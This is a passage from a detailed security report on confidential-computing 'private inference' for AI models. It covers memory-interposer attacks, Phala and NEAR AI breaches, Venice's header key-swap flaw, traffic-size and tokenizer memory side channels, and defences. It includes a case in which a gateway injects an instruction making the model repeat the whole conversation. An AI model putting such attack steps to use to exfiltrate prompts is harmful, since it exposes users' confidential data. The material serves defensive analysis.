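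The companies published these limits before the attacks, but some of Intel's own descriptions claimed broader protection. In an earlier white paper, Intel says that TDX strengthens the defence against limited forms of physical attack, including capturing, modifying and aliasing memory contents. The paper excludes only replay, which means putting old data back in memory.

*Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing*, a technical paper (Intel, November 2025), lists confidentiality against physical attackers as "partial" and protection from replay as absent. The encryption is reliable only against someone who sees the ciphertext once, for example by removing a memory module from a machine that has just lost power. It is not reliable against an interposer, which can capture the ciphertext thousands of times as the memory changes.

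Processors with the newer memory-integrity mode resist Battering RAM better. The processor stores a short check code with each 64-byte line of memory and verifies the code when it reads the line back. Intel recommends this mode against aliasing and offers it on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 chips. The codes take up space that the memory would otherwise use to correct errors, so the operator gives up some reliability. The mode can't detect a passive interposer like the one in TEE.fail, because it doesn't alter the data. It also doesn't stop replay through an interposer, because the old data comes back with a code that is still valid.

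A software update can't repair the encryption. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption engine on current processors through microcode. The older consumer version of SGX resisted these attacks because it changed an input to the encryption at every write, so the same data was encrypted differently each time. But it could protect only up to 512 MB of memory. Intel moved to the current, weaker method to support up to 1 TB on servers, and later discontinued the consumer version, partly for performance reasons. *TEE Anchor*, published in September 2026, concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic this year.

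Programmers can add some protection themselves by mixing random values into sensitive data. Intel warns that adding them only once just makes the attacker's dictionary larger. The random values have to change at every write, which takes extra storage. This might be practical for a signing key or a TLS key, but it is hardly practical for everything a virtual machine keeps in memory.

### Guards, insiders and shipments

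The TEE.fail poster states that users of TEEs "must ensure they trust their cloud". This advice is awkward for customers who bought private inference to avoid having to trust the cloud. Intel and AMD designed their server TEEs for data centres, where the operator provides the physical security. A provider can honestly promise that its administrators can't read prompts remotely, but that promise is much weaker for a technician with physical access to the server.

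A guarded building is still a serious obstacle. An attacker has to get to the right server, switch it off, fit the interposer, take control of the host and later remove the equipment, without a colleague or a monitoring system raising the alarm. The Chinese groups described earlier got everything they wanted over the network, and most groups would presumably keep trying that first. For an outsider with no help inside, a physical attack on a well-run data centre may be close to impossible.

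A state can try to recruit an insider. RAND's experts rated bribery as much more feasible than breaking hardware protections. With cheap interposers, a bribed technician no longer needs a laboratory's worth of equipment or much skill in electronics to break those protections. Technicians routinely replace faulty memory modules, so a short outage with a ticket marked "memory error" wouldn't look strange. The draft SL5 standard requires two cleared people to be present at all times, which would help because the state would have to recruit both.

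Servers also spend time outside the guarded building. In *Intel SGX seems dead for blockchain applications*, a discussion on the Polkadot blockchain's forum, one participant jokes that a delivery worker could attack every processor on its way to a big SGX user such as Amazon. An intelligence service could easily intercept such a shipment. The participant advises buying processors for cash from shops in random cities, but a cloud provider that orders thousands of them can't do that.

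A provider can make a key stolen in transit useless by resetting each machine's identity before adding the machine to its list of approved hardware. The stolen key will then carry an old identity that isn't on the list. If the provider resets a machine after listing it, the thief can go on using the old identity until someone removes it from the list. Intel supports this kind of reset, called an SGX Factory Reset, but *TEE Anchor* mentions resettable identifiers as future work, which suggests that not every processor has them yet.

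If someone hid an interposer in the server before delivery, a reset would not remove it. The attacker could then monitor the server's memory despite guards and locked doors, while the owner vouched for the machine in good faith. Such an implant would be much harder to build than the published equipment, because it would have to work unattended and get its data out.

All of this assumes that the attacker needs a server in the provider's building. If the client trusts every genuine Intel machine, a state can take the key from a server in its own laboratory, where the provider's guards cannot stop it.

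### Proving who holds the machine

Attestation gives no details of the environment in which a machine runs. In June 2025, some months before the disclosure of TEE.fail, *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* proposed adding evidence that the machine is in a trusted data centre. Since then, several groups have designed custody endorsements, which are signed statements of who physically controls a given server.

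The simplest version is a list of allowed processors. Each server processor has a unique identity, and the chip maker's certificates tie its attestation keys to that identity. Someone who steals a key can sign any quote but can't change which chip the certificate names. A client with a list of the provider's chips will therefore reject a quote signed with a key taken from a chip in the state's laboratory. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting such lists or similar checks on location, and Apple's ledger of Google Cloud hardware serves the same purpose.

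With Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, the law firm doesn't need to keep a complete list of the provider's machines. The draft specification *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026) describes how it works. The cloud provider reads a platform identity from each of its machines and signs a statement linking that identity to the owner's name, preferably a web domain. The law firm's software verifies the quote as usual, looks for an endorsement with the same identity and checks who signed it. Intel has released open-source tools for both sides.

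The firm still has to decide whose signatures to accept, because the draft sets up no common authority. It also has to check the owner's name, because Intel's verifier only reports the name and leaves the decision to the customer's policy. Software that skips this check could accept an endorsement for the wrong company. The signer and the owner may also be different organisations, for example when a cloud provider signs for a customer that owns the machines.

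Withdrawing an endorsement is harder than issuing one. Bronk and colleagues define no way to revoke a single endorsement, and Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years by default. If a provider sells a server after three years without resetting it, the endorsement will still identify the machine as the provider's for two more years, and the buyer can extract the machine's key with an interposer. The draft advises shorter lifetimes and a factory reset when the owner changes. A provider can also revoke the certificate that signed a whole batch of endorsements, but must then reissue the other endorsements in the batch.

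*TEE Anchor* uses the same basic idea but includes a revocation list, so the owner can withdraw a single machine without waiting for the chip maker. Intel's scheme covers only Intel's processors, while *TEE Anchor* also works with AMD's and is designed for Arm's, though the Arm version could be tested only in emulation. The extra check took only about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines.

AMD already has something similar for cloud providers. A provider's machines can sign their reports with a key derived from a seed that AMD holds for that provider, instead of a key derived from the chip's own secret. If a client accepts only reports signed with this kind of key, an AMD server in a private laboratory should fail the check even if its owner has extracted everything the chip contains. AMD appears to offer this only to cloud providers, so a bank or ministry with its own servers would need another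 method.

These checks would force a state to attack a particular provider, where before it could use any server on the market. They take only a few milliseconds and are a large improvement, but they don't protect against a bribed technician. A key taken from an endorsed machine comes with that machine's identity, so quotes forged with it will pass the custody check from anywhere in the world. The technician needs to succeed only once, unless the key is an Intel key and the client is strict. Such a client would reject the key after the next security update, because the update changes the key that Intel certifies, and the state would then have to arrange another visit. *TEE Anchor* explicitly excludes from its threat model physical access to the organisation's own machines, whether through mismanagement or tampering in the supply chain.

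A design called Data Center Execution Assurance would make the stolen key less useful on its own. *Mind the Gap*, a post from Flashbots, a research group that works on Ethereum, describes it as combining two roots of trust, one from the chip maker and one from the data centre's operator. *Proof of Cloud* gives the full design. The operator's root of trust comes from a TPM, a security component that stores keys and signs statements about its computer, or from a virtual TPM that runs on the host. The cloud provider certifies the TPM's key, and the TEE's quote identifies the TPM it is using. A thief with only the Intel key couldn't produce the TPM's signature.

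*TEE Anchor* objects that a TPM adds delay and new flaws. The delay is 300 to 550 milliseconds, which a client that checks once per session could tolerate. The flaws matter more, since researchers used the TPM-Fail attack in 2020 to extract TPM keys without touching the machine. An attacker who had already taken over the host to carry out TEE.fail might also be able to make its TPM sign what they needed. Even so, they would have to defeat a second component or keep their access to the host, whereas with the other schemes they need only the extracted key.

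In all of these schemes, the company that owns the servers has a large say in which machines count as its own. This suits a customer who trusts the provider's buildings and fears an outsider. It is much less help to the French ministry worried about American legal orders, because a provider under such an order could vouch for an intelligence agency's machine.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which is separate from the paper of that name, spreads the decision over several organisations. Its members keep a signed, append-only registry of which chip is at which location, and each new entry needs a majority vote. According to *TEE Anchor*, registration can involve a visit to the machine by members, tamper-evident radio tags and the TPM check. This is expensive for a large cloud that adds servers every day, but a ministry might think it worthwhile for the few machines that handle its prompts. A visit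 establishes only where the machine was that day, so members rely on the radio tag to detect whether anyone has opened or moved it since.

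## Does the software inside the protected machine hold up?

A bug in the program that runs the model can expose customers' prompts even if the provider guards its servers perfectly. That program has to read prompts unencrypted, and it takes input from anyone who can send it a request. In 2026 intruders breached two companies that sell private inference, NEAR AI once and Phala twice. There is no public evidence that a state was behind any of these breaches, but a state could have used the same methods.

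### Code inside a NEAR AI server

NEAR AI runs AI models in confidential virtual machines using SGLang, an open-source inference engine (the program that loads a model and uses it to answer requests). In November 2026 an intruder used a flaw in SGLang to run their own code on one of these servers. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder could have observed the requests the server processed on 8 November, "including requests running in confidential mode".

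Andrew Miller, a researcher who has audited similar services, explains the attack in more detail in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026). SGLang has a control route for updating a model's weights, and data sent to that route can end up running as code, so an administrator password should protect it. NEAR AI's configuration never set one. The only remaining barrier was NEAR AI's proxy, the program that decrypts each request and passes it to the engine, and a bug in the proxy let a request from outside reach the control routes.

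The intruder didn't need to break the memory encryption or forge an attestation for either step. The launch measurement would still have matched, so the law firm's software would have sent the contract.

NEAR AI has confirmed that the intruder obtained:

- account details of about 100 users of Private Chat, a product it had already deprecated
- chat history, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system outside the TEE
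- API keys (access codes for its service) belonging to two cloud customers, which appeared in logs.

The company found no sign that the intruder had opened stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files. It says the intruder could have read confidential requests, but not whether they did. Miller dates the attack to between 6 and 8 November, while NEAR AI mentions exposed requests only for the 8th. Both can be right if the intruder needed two days to get the code running, but a customer who sent something sensitive on the 6th or 7th has reason to ask whether it was exposed.

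NEAR AI's intruder also moved in an unusual direction, starting inside a confidential virtual machine and going from there into the company's ordinary systems. The BRICKSTORM group worked the opposite way, from management servers towards the virtual machines. Memory encryption keeps the host out of the machine, but it doesn't stop a hijacked program inside it from connecting to other computers. Strict limits on those connections might have confined the damage to one server.

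If the intruder had copied the private key that decrypts clients' requests, they could have posed as the server even after losing access to it. NEAR AI doesn't list such a key among its losses, and says it has replaced all its credentials. Apple's design for Google Cloud keeps these keys in a separate confidential virtual machine to guard against this kind of theft.

### The same engine at many providers

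Two weeks before NEAR AI's report, a different SGLang bug affected Cloudflare's AI service. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) explains that mismatched settings triggered the bug, which exposed parts of the key-value cache from one request to another. SGLang computes this cache from the prompt's text, so exposing one customer's cache to another can reveal something about the first customer's prompt.

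A TEE wouldn't have prevented this. Inside a confidential virtual machine, the engine keeps all its users' caches in the same protected memory and has to separate them itself. The hardware can't check whether the engine is reading the right customer's data.

Open-source engines are attractive targets because many providers use the same ones. An attacker can study SGLang's code without alerting anyone, then try any flaw they find on every service that runs it, with or without a TEE. Miller describes a recent wave of AI-assisted exploits against inference providers, and a state has the models and staff to do the same. A widely used engine also has more people looking for its bugs, but that helps only if they report a flaw before someone exploits it.

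### Seventeen hours on Phala's customer machines

Phala rents out confidential virtual machines and runs its own inference service. On 31 May 2026 an attacker began changing other customers' machines. The company's management interface let a customer change a machine by giving its ID. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) explains that some parts of the interface never checked whether the person making the change owned the machine.

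The attacker used this to replace the pre-launch script, a short program that runs with full privileges just before the customer's own software starts. By then the machine has already decrypted the customer's stored secrets. Saving the change restarted the machine, so the new script ran immediately and copied the secrets to the attacker's server. The machine then started as normal.

The first confirmed change to a customer's machine came at 22:26 UTC. A customer reported something odd at 14:47 the next day, and Phala fixed the interface an hour later, a little over 17 hours after that first change. By then the script had reached about 100 machines. The attacker had sent only three to five requests a minute to stay below simple rate limits. Phala kept a full log of changes, which helped it undo them, but nobody was watching it during the attack.

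Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026), published on the day of the fix, said the script "may have accessed" decrypted secrets. Five days later, the post-mortem advised customers to treat every affected machine as compromised. The exposed secrets included passwords, keys to other services, and keys that Phala's key service had issued to the machines. The script also looked for cryptocurrency wallets, which suggests the attacker wanted money. It couldn't reach wallets or anything else inside the customers' software, because that software hadn't started yet.

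As Phala stresses, the attack didn't affect the TEE hardware or the attestation chain, but the machines still received their keys while running the attacker's script. A key broker that accepts only measurements approved by the machine's owner could have withheld the keys, if the measurement covered the script. Customers who used Phala's blockchain-based key service weren't affected, because changes to their machines go through a separate path that the bug couldn't reach.

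The attacker found targets in a public list of applications and in other open sources, and Phala gives attestation data as an example of the latter. Publishing this data lets outsiders check a service. Here it may also have helped the attacker choose machines, though a machine's ID alone should never have been enough to change it.

An AI coding assistant had helped write the faulty code, which used a simpler lookup without the ownership check. Phala's tests and human reviewers missed the omission. The company now runs an automatic test that rejects any such code without the check.

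### Two million prompts with fake secrets

Most inference providers don't use TEEs, and customers have little more than a written policy by which to judge what happens to their prompts. HD Moore, a researcher at the security company Dragos, found a way to test those policies from outside. Between July and November 2026, his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained canaries, which are fake secrets planted to reveal when someone uses them.

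*Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes several kinds of fake secrets: access keys for an empty Amazon cloud account, passwords for remote login, unique web addresses and references to private code repositories. The team sent each secret once, to one provider, and controlled the systems that would receive any attempt to use it. If someone used a secret, the team could tell which prompt it came from and which provider had received it.

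Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports three breached providers, stolen prompts and services that ignored zero-data-retention settings. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the thefts lasted months. Zero data retention is a promise not to routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. As Constantin (2026) points out in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, even a provider that keeps this promise can't protect prompts from an attacker who is already inside and copies them as they arrive.

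The method is good at catching thieves who want money. Suppose that one provider received 40,000 of the prompts, and that a thief there read one prompt in 1,000 and tried one in ten of the secrets they saw. Each fake secret would then have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being tried, and the chance that the thief would try at least one is

1 − 0.9999^40,000 ≈ 98%.

An intelligence service that collects prompts for information about a ministry or a company does not need to log in with any passwords it finds. If it never tries one, the planted passwords cannot expose it, however many the researchers plant, though it might still open one of the unique web addresses by mistake. The three breaches are therefore a minimum, and the study gives almost no information about how many providers a careful state group has entered.

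A triggered canary also doesn't always identify the company at fault, because a provider may pass requests on to someone else. OpenRouter, which routes requests from a single interface to many inference providers, is now checking network paths for such forwarding.

OpenRouter, the most prominent company to act on the study, announced on 22 November in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and notified all customers who might be affected. It also withdrew zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's access point for one model. Some of these withdrawals were precautionary, so 125 isn't a count of leaks. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems, and it plans to run similar tests continuously.

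OpenRouter still hadn't named the three providers on 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Miller, relying on a post on X, says they were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. OpenRouter links to notices from a different set of companies, Novita, Phala and Together. Together's notice concerns prompts that leaked in June and July.

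### A Phala server outside the protection

Of the three, Phala is the most relevant to private inference because, according to Miller, it offers only inference in TEEs. OpenRouter had been sending Phala about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, most of its traffic, and sent none after 11 November.

According to Miller, the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, which is used to test software without all of its normal protection. The attacker also had to get through systems that the TEE didn't cover. Citing Phala's own incident report, Miller identifies the route as a monitoring dashboard. He concludes that a properly used TEE should have stopped the theft.

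Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar problems at Phala, where production traffic passed through software left in a development bypass mode.

A client that strictly checked the server's attestation should have refused to send it anything. But Phala's customers normally check a gateway and rely on it to verify the model servers, and people who come through an aggregator such as OpenRouter may leave every check to someone else. The law firm had chosen a company that sells only TEE-protected services, so it could reasonably believe that a TEE was protecting its contract.

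### A gateway that can change the key

Gateways are common targets even in systems that don't use TEEs. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz found 294 of 3,074 gateways running LiteLLM, a program that routes requests to AI models, accepted the example administrator key. An intruder with that key could take the gateway's keys for its AI providers.

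In August, *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) described three compromises of AI systems that Microsoft had observed, including attacks on LiteLLM gateways. Some of the intruders harvested credentials or mined cryptocurrency, which looks more like crime than espionage, but access to a gateway that handles unencrypted prompts would be just as useful to a spy.

End-to-end encryption should make a compromised gateway much less useful to an attacker. Venice, which resells private inference, can see prompts sent to its basic TEE models before they reach the protected machine. With its end-to-end encrypted models, the customer's device encrypts the prompt before sending it, and Venice says in its documentation that "only the TEE can decrypt" it.

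A researcher who writes as KTibow found a gap in this protection when the answer is sent back to the customer. To encrypt the answer, the TEE needs the customer's public key. Venice's format, which NEAR AI designed, sends that key in a header outside the encrypted part of the request. Miller reports that Venice's server, which sits between the customer and the TEE, rewrites this header on every request, which means it can substitute a different key.

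In simplified form, the customer's device and the TEE agree on a key as in TLS. The device has a secret *c* and sends *g*^*c* in the header. The TEE has a secret *t*, encrypts the answer with a key derived from *g*^(*ct*), and returns it with *g*^*t*.

Now suppose an intruder on Venice's server replaces *g*^*c* with *g*^*v*, where *v* is a secret they chose. The TEE cannot detect the change to the header, so it encrypts the answer with a key derived from *g*^(*vt*). The intruder can compute this key from *v* and *g*^*t* and read the answer. They can then encrypt the answer again for the customer's real key and send it on, so the customer may notice nothing.

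The answer alone may give away much of the law firm's contract, since a summary repeats the main terms. KTibow also pointed out on X on 25 November that Venice or Phala could add an instruction telling the model to repeat everything so far. The TEE would then decrypt the prompt and return the whole conversation encrypted to the intruder's key, so the intruder could read it.

This attack works without a false attestation or a stolen TEE key, because the genuine machine is running the right program and that program follows a protocol that trusts the header. A better protocol would put the customer's key and all the messages inside a single encrypted package, and the TEE would ignore any key or instruction outside it. An intruder on the gateway could then drop or delay a request, but couldn't change who can read the answer.

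KTibow reported a weakness, but there is no evidence that anyone has used it to read customers' answers. Venice doesn't appear to have replied publicly. Miller says Phala still had the same format available as a legacy option, so the problem isn't limited to one reseller.

A government could use this weakness without hacking anyone, by ordering Venice to swap the key for one customer. The swap would require no help from Intel or NVIDIA and no change to the attested software, and it would not appear in the transparency log.

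### What the volunteer auditors saw

Outside auditors nearly prevented the NEAR AI breach. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, has published a review of every NEAR AI software image since July 2026. It noted in August that SGLang's control routes required no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them from outside requests.

The auditors missed the two facts that made the missing password dangerous: one of the routes could run code, and a bug in the proxy let outside requests through. In its account of the incident, which Miller quotes, teemoon says its audits "recorded the open door and missed both" steps of the attack. A password should have blocked the attack even if nobody had found either bug. But a missing password behind a working proxy looks like a minor fault, and teemoon had dozens of images to review.

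Volunteers had also reviewed the code with the Venice flaw four times since March without finding the flaw. Miller wrote one of the reviews himself, and Juraj Bednar, who built a program that encrypts requests to Venice on the user's own computer, wrote two. However, Bednar (2026) concluded in August that Venice's design "does not guarantee end-to-end encryption and non-logging in its current form", a correct general warning that came three months before KTibow described this particular attack.

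Miller also helps outsiders check services through a public tracker, *Is private inference real yet?*, which requests attestations from providers and records the gaps. In one run, a Venice model labelled as end-to-end encrypted had no attestation available, and a request for another timed out. According to the tracker, even a model that passes its tests may not be private from end to end. It described a weakness in NEAR AI's gateway as "narrowed, not closed" after NEAR AI made several fixes in March and April.

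These volunteers do work that larger companies pay for. Meta had professionals review WhatsApp's service, and Apple pays outsiders who find serious flaws. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software beneath NEAR AI, Phala and Venice, zkSecurity's 2025 review of their shared dstack toolkit. He also knows of no private inference provider whose bug bounty covers this software.

Public code helps attackers as well as auditors. Anyone could see that NEAR AI's configuration set no password, and the attacker may have found this out there. Keeping the code secret would leave customers no way to check the provider's claims. But publishing it improves security only if someone competent has time to follow up every odd detail. An intelligence service can assign staff to do this full-time, while Bednar did his August review over a few days with some spare Venice credits.

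### Whether the TEE did its job

Miller describes the NEAR AI breach as a case of vulnerable software "while the TEE did its job". NEAR AI similarly says in its report that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from a flaw in the software inside the protected machine.

This is accurate and consistent with NVIDIA's list of exclusions, which includes vulnerable inference code. The distinction also matters for repairs, because NEAR AI could fix the flaw on all its servers within days, and clients can refuse the old version once its measurement comes off their lists. A stolen root seed or weak memory encryption remains a problem until the operator replaces the chip.

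However, the defence is not worth much to customers whose prompts were on the affected server. They paid to keep their prompts secret, and an intruder could have read them as easily as on a server with no TEE. NEAR AI advertises inference that is "private by default, verifiable by design", but the program that customers could verify had an unprotected control route.

The defence fits Phala's November breach even less well. If the server was in a bypass mode, the TEE didn't fail, but it wasn't protecting the server either. The main thing a private inference company sells is making sure that every production server uses the TEE.

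Miller also considers whether TEE providers did worse than others in the Dragos study. Phala was apparently one of the three companies that OpenRouter removed, although TEE providers handle 0.5% or less of OpenRouter's roughly 25 trillion tokens a day. As he says, the sample is small. Token counts are also a poor basis for comparison, because a small company can be breached as easily as a large one, perhaps more easily if it has few security staff. The comparison doesn't show that TEEs make a service less safe, but it also doesn't support the idea that buying from a TEE provider is enough to be secure.

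The defence is strongest against attackers who start on the host, because they still have to get through the TEE. It is much weaker against a state that can search an inference engine for flaws and send its attack as an ordinary request. NEAR AI's intruder ran code on only one server, but the company had to fix all its inference servers, so scattering requests as Apple does would have helped little.

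By Miller's dates, that intruder had access for about two days. They downloaded account records and agents' logs from several systems, which gave NEAR AI more to notice. A state group that wanted only prompts could have stayed on the inference server and copied them as they arrived.

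## What an observer can learn without reading the encrypted data

A state can learn about a customer's prompts even if the service has no bugs, nobody has stolen a key and every TEE works as designed. Encryption hides the content of a message but not its length or timing. A host that can't read a confidential virtual machine's memory can still observe which parts of that memory a program uses. An attacker who keeps a copy of the ciphertext may also be able to decrypt it later.

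### Topics from packet sizes

A model generates its answer one token at a time, and most services stream it, which means sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. The ciphers in TLS preserve length:

size of ciphertext = size of plaintext + a constant.

If a service sends one token per packet, anyone who can see the encrypted traffic can work out the length of each token. "The merger is void" would appear as 3, 7, 3 and 5 characters, counting the spaces. Many sentences fit those four lengths, but very few texts fit a sequence of several hundred. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) recounts that Weiss and colleagues used such sequences to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%. The time between packets also helps, because some tokens take longer to generate than others.

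A TEE does not prevent these leaks. The confidential virtual machine encrypts the answer before sending it, but the packets have the same sizes and timing as those from an ordinary server. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) treats such leaks as by-products of efficient design, not defects in the encryption. A service could avoid most of them by sending each answer in one piece, padded to a fixed length, but users would have to wait for the whole answer before reading any of it.

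In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tested whether an observer could detect one topic, the legality of money laundering, without reconstructing any text. They sent 100 phrasings of the question to each of 28 commercial models, 100 times each, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They added random spaces to make every query unique, so that a provider couldn't answer from a cache. They trained three kinds of classifier on the packet sizes and timings, and tested them on 20 phrasings that the classifiers hadn't seen. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored more than 97% on a measure that rewards both catching the topic and avoiding false alarms.

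### When one conversation in 10,000 matters

Almost half of the conversations in that experiment were about money laundering. In real traffic hardly any would be, and that changes what a flag is worth. Suppose a state monitors a million conversations, of which 1 in 10,000 are on the topic, so 100 in all. Its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags 90 real conversations and about 1,000 others, so the share of flags that are right is

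90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%.

This share is the detector's precision, and the 90% is its recall. An observer can raise precision by flagging only the strongest matches, but this lowers recall. McDonald and Bar Or projected the precision of their own detectors at the same 1 in 10,000. The table shows six of the 28 models.

| Model tested | Tokens per packet (estimate) | Precision at 5% recall | At 20% recall | At 50% recall |
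|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1-mini | 1 | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Anthropic Claude 3 Haiku | 6 | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18 | 100% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Google Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

For 17 models, precision was still 100% at 20% recall. That looks far better than 8%, but it is an extrapolation from a small test. The published figures suggest that each test included about 2,340 unrelated conversations, because a single false alarm among that many gives the 10.5% in the table:

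0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000/2,340) ≈ 10.5%.

"100%" apparently means no false alarms in about 2,340 tries. A detector with the 0.1% false-alarm rate of the earlier example would have no false alarms in a test of that size about one time in ten. Seventeen results without a false alarm are unlikely to be luck, but the test can't show how any one detector would perform on real traffic. For half of its flags to be right at 20% recall, a detector's false-alarm rate would have to be no higher than about 1 in 50,000. McDonald and Bar Or advise interpreting the results conservatively for much the same reason, though they also found that detectors improved with more training data.

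Precision also depends on how common the topic is among the people the state is watching. If 1 in 100 of a ministry's conversations are on the topic, the detector with 8% precision in the general population has about 90% precision there. The method is therefore much better for following up an existing suspicion than for finding a suspect among millions of people.

### Padding, batching and newer attacks

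McDonald and Bar Or tried three defences on GPT-4o-mini, one of the models most exposed to the attack. Adding random text to each packet cut the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending tokens in batches of five cut it from 98.2% to 94.8%, although batching worked much better on most other models. Injecting fake packets cut it from 98.1% to 93.3% and typically doubled or tripled the traffic. They thought random padding probably made the attack impractical with current techniques, but that none of the three defences gave complete protection.

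Providers disagreed about whether they were responsible for fixing this leak. After a warning in June 2025, OpenAI and xAI fixed it in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some others declined to act, and some never replied.

*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger attack, published at about the same time. It examined seven common ways of deploying a model and found full defences in only one. The attacker first uses the same application as an ordinary customer and records many conversations with their traffic patterns. The attacker then finds the recordings most similar to a victim's traffic, has a language model write text that would produce the same pattern, and refines the guess. In tests on legal material, this recovered about 80% of the content of answers and 55% of prompts. An attempt counted as a success if the text was at least 50% similar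 in meaning to the original, so the law firm's adversary would get the gist of a contract but not its exact wording.

In September 2026, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues released a public benchmark of 60,000 conversations in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. From traffic alone, they were 97.7% accurate at identifying which of ten models was answering and 76.7% accurate at identifying which of six kinds of prompt the user had sent. They also recorded teams of AI agents working together on one of ten tasks, such as contract analysis, and identified the task correctly in up to 90.7% of cases.

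These figures probably overstate what a real attacker could do. The 60,000 conversations came from only 60 prompts, the models were small and ran on the researchers' own server, and the classifier, unlike a real observer, always chose from a short list that contained the right answer.

### Whether traffic analysis identifies a person

Someone watching a home or mobile connection usually knows whose it is, because the internet provider has the subscriber's name. Office traffic is harder to trace to one person because many people share the connection. *Detecting Shadow AI* notes that network traffic doesn't show which user or program produced it. An observer outside the law firm would learn that someone there had asked about money laundering, but would need another source to find out who.

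Apple and Google use relays to hide a customer's address from the AI service, but an observer on the customer's own line still sees it. Unless the relay or the service changes the sizes and timing of the encrypted data, that observer also sees the pattern of the answer.

An observer who can see both sides of a relay may be able to match incoming and outgoing traffic. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) claims to make it "computationally infeasible" to distinguish one user's data from the rest. But The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that NCC Group found a timing leak in the relay that could "unmask" users under certain conditions. Google rated the risk low because traffic from many users creates a lot of noise. That rating is reasonable for an attacker who watches the network briefly, but a state that had watched both sides for months could probably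 average out much of the noise for a user who sent many requests.

### Prompts from memory access patterns

A hostile host can learn much more about the text itself by observing memory accesses. Before a model can process a prompt, a program called the tokenizer splits it into pieces and looks up each piece's token number in a table. Each entry has its own location in memory, so the locations the tokenizer reads depend on the text. Memory encryption hides the contents of those locations but not which ones the tokenizer reads.

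*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues) shows how a host can follow these visits on Intel's TDX. The host still manages the virtual machine's memory, so it can temporarily block access to a 4 KB page. When the tokenizer needs that page, the processor notifies the host. The host then uses the processor's cache, a small, fast memory it shares with the virtual machine, to narrow the visit down to 64 bytes, which is usually enough to identify the table entry.

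The attacker first has to locate the table's entries by sending known prompts and watching which pages the tokenizer accesses. This took about six hours, and the result stayed valid until the program restarted. After that, the attacker needed to watch each prompt only once. Out of 500 test questions, the attack recovered 287 perfectly with Llama 3.2 and 316 with Gemma 3. In a second test with invented personal details, it recovered US social security numbers exactly in 91% and 99.8% of cases. Tokenizing a question under observation took well under half a second, so a user would hardly notice.

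The attack requires control of the host, which UNC3886 had, but no interposer or other physical access. Running the model on a GPU doesn't prevent it, because tokenization normally still happens on the CPU. But the experiment was simpler than a commercial service. The virtual machine had one processor core, ran the popular open-source program llama.cpp and handled one prompt at a time. A busy server that tokenizes many prompts at once would be harder to follow. Frequent restarts, which Apple uses for its shared inference software on Google Cloud, would also force the attacker to find the table again each time.

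The prompt often identifies the sender, although the access pattern doesn't. Spreading requests over thousands of servers, as Apple does, helps only against an attacker who controls a few of them.

Chip makers leave this problem to software developers. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) states that software inside the TEE can prevent the attack by following Intel's guidance, and AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) classes the techniques as known, documented and outside SEV-SNP's threat model. Google also left memory access patterns out of its security review of TDX 1.5, "despite the known risk". Hornetz and colleagues warned Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025, so they have had a year to change their tokenizers.

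### Hiding the lookups

The usual defence is oblivious RAM, a way of storing data so that any two sequences of lookups of the same length look alike to an observer. In one simple version, the program shuffles the table into a secret order and keeps a small private store of entries it has already used. Suppose the word "merger" appears three times in the law firm's contract. For the first lookup, the program reads the shuffled slot that holds "merger". For the other two, it finds the entry in the private store and reads an unused dummy slot each time, so the host sees reads of three unrelated slots.

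Once the private store is full, the program has to reshuffle the whole table, which is slow. In tests reported in *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tokenization took 114 times as long with this method. A tokenizer's table never changes, so OTRO can keep several dozen copies, each in a different secret order, and reshuffle used copies in the background while others handle new lookups. It also splits long prompts so that the GPU can start on the first part while the CPU tokenizes the next.

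In a TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100, OTRO roughly doubled the delay before the first token for 2,000-word prompts, to about a quarter of a second. For 100,000-word prompts, three of the four models started answering slightly sooner than with an ordinary tokenizer, because OTRO's work overlapped with the GPU's. The copies took 1.2 to 2.4 GB of extra memory, which is little for an AI server. OTRO worked badly only with Gemma-3-4B, a small model that processes prompts too fast for the reshuffling to keep up.

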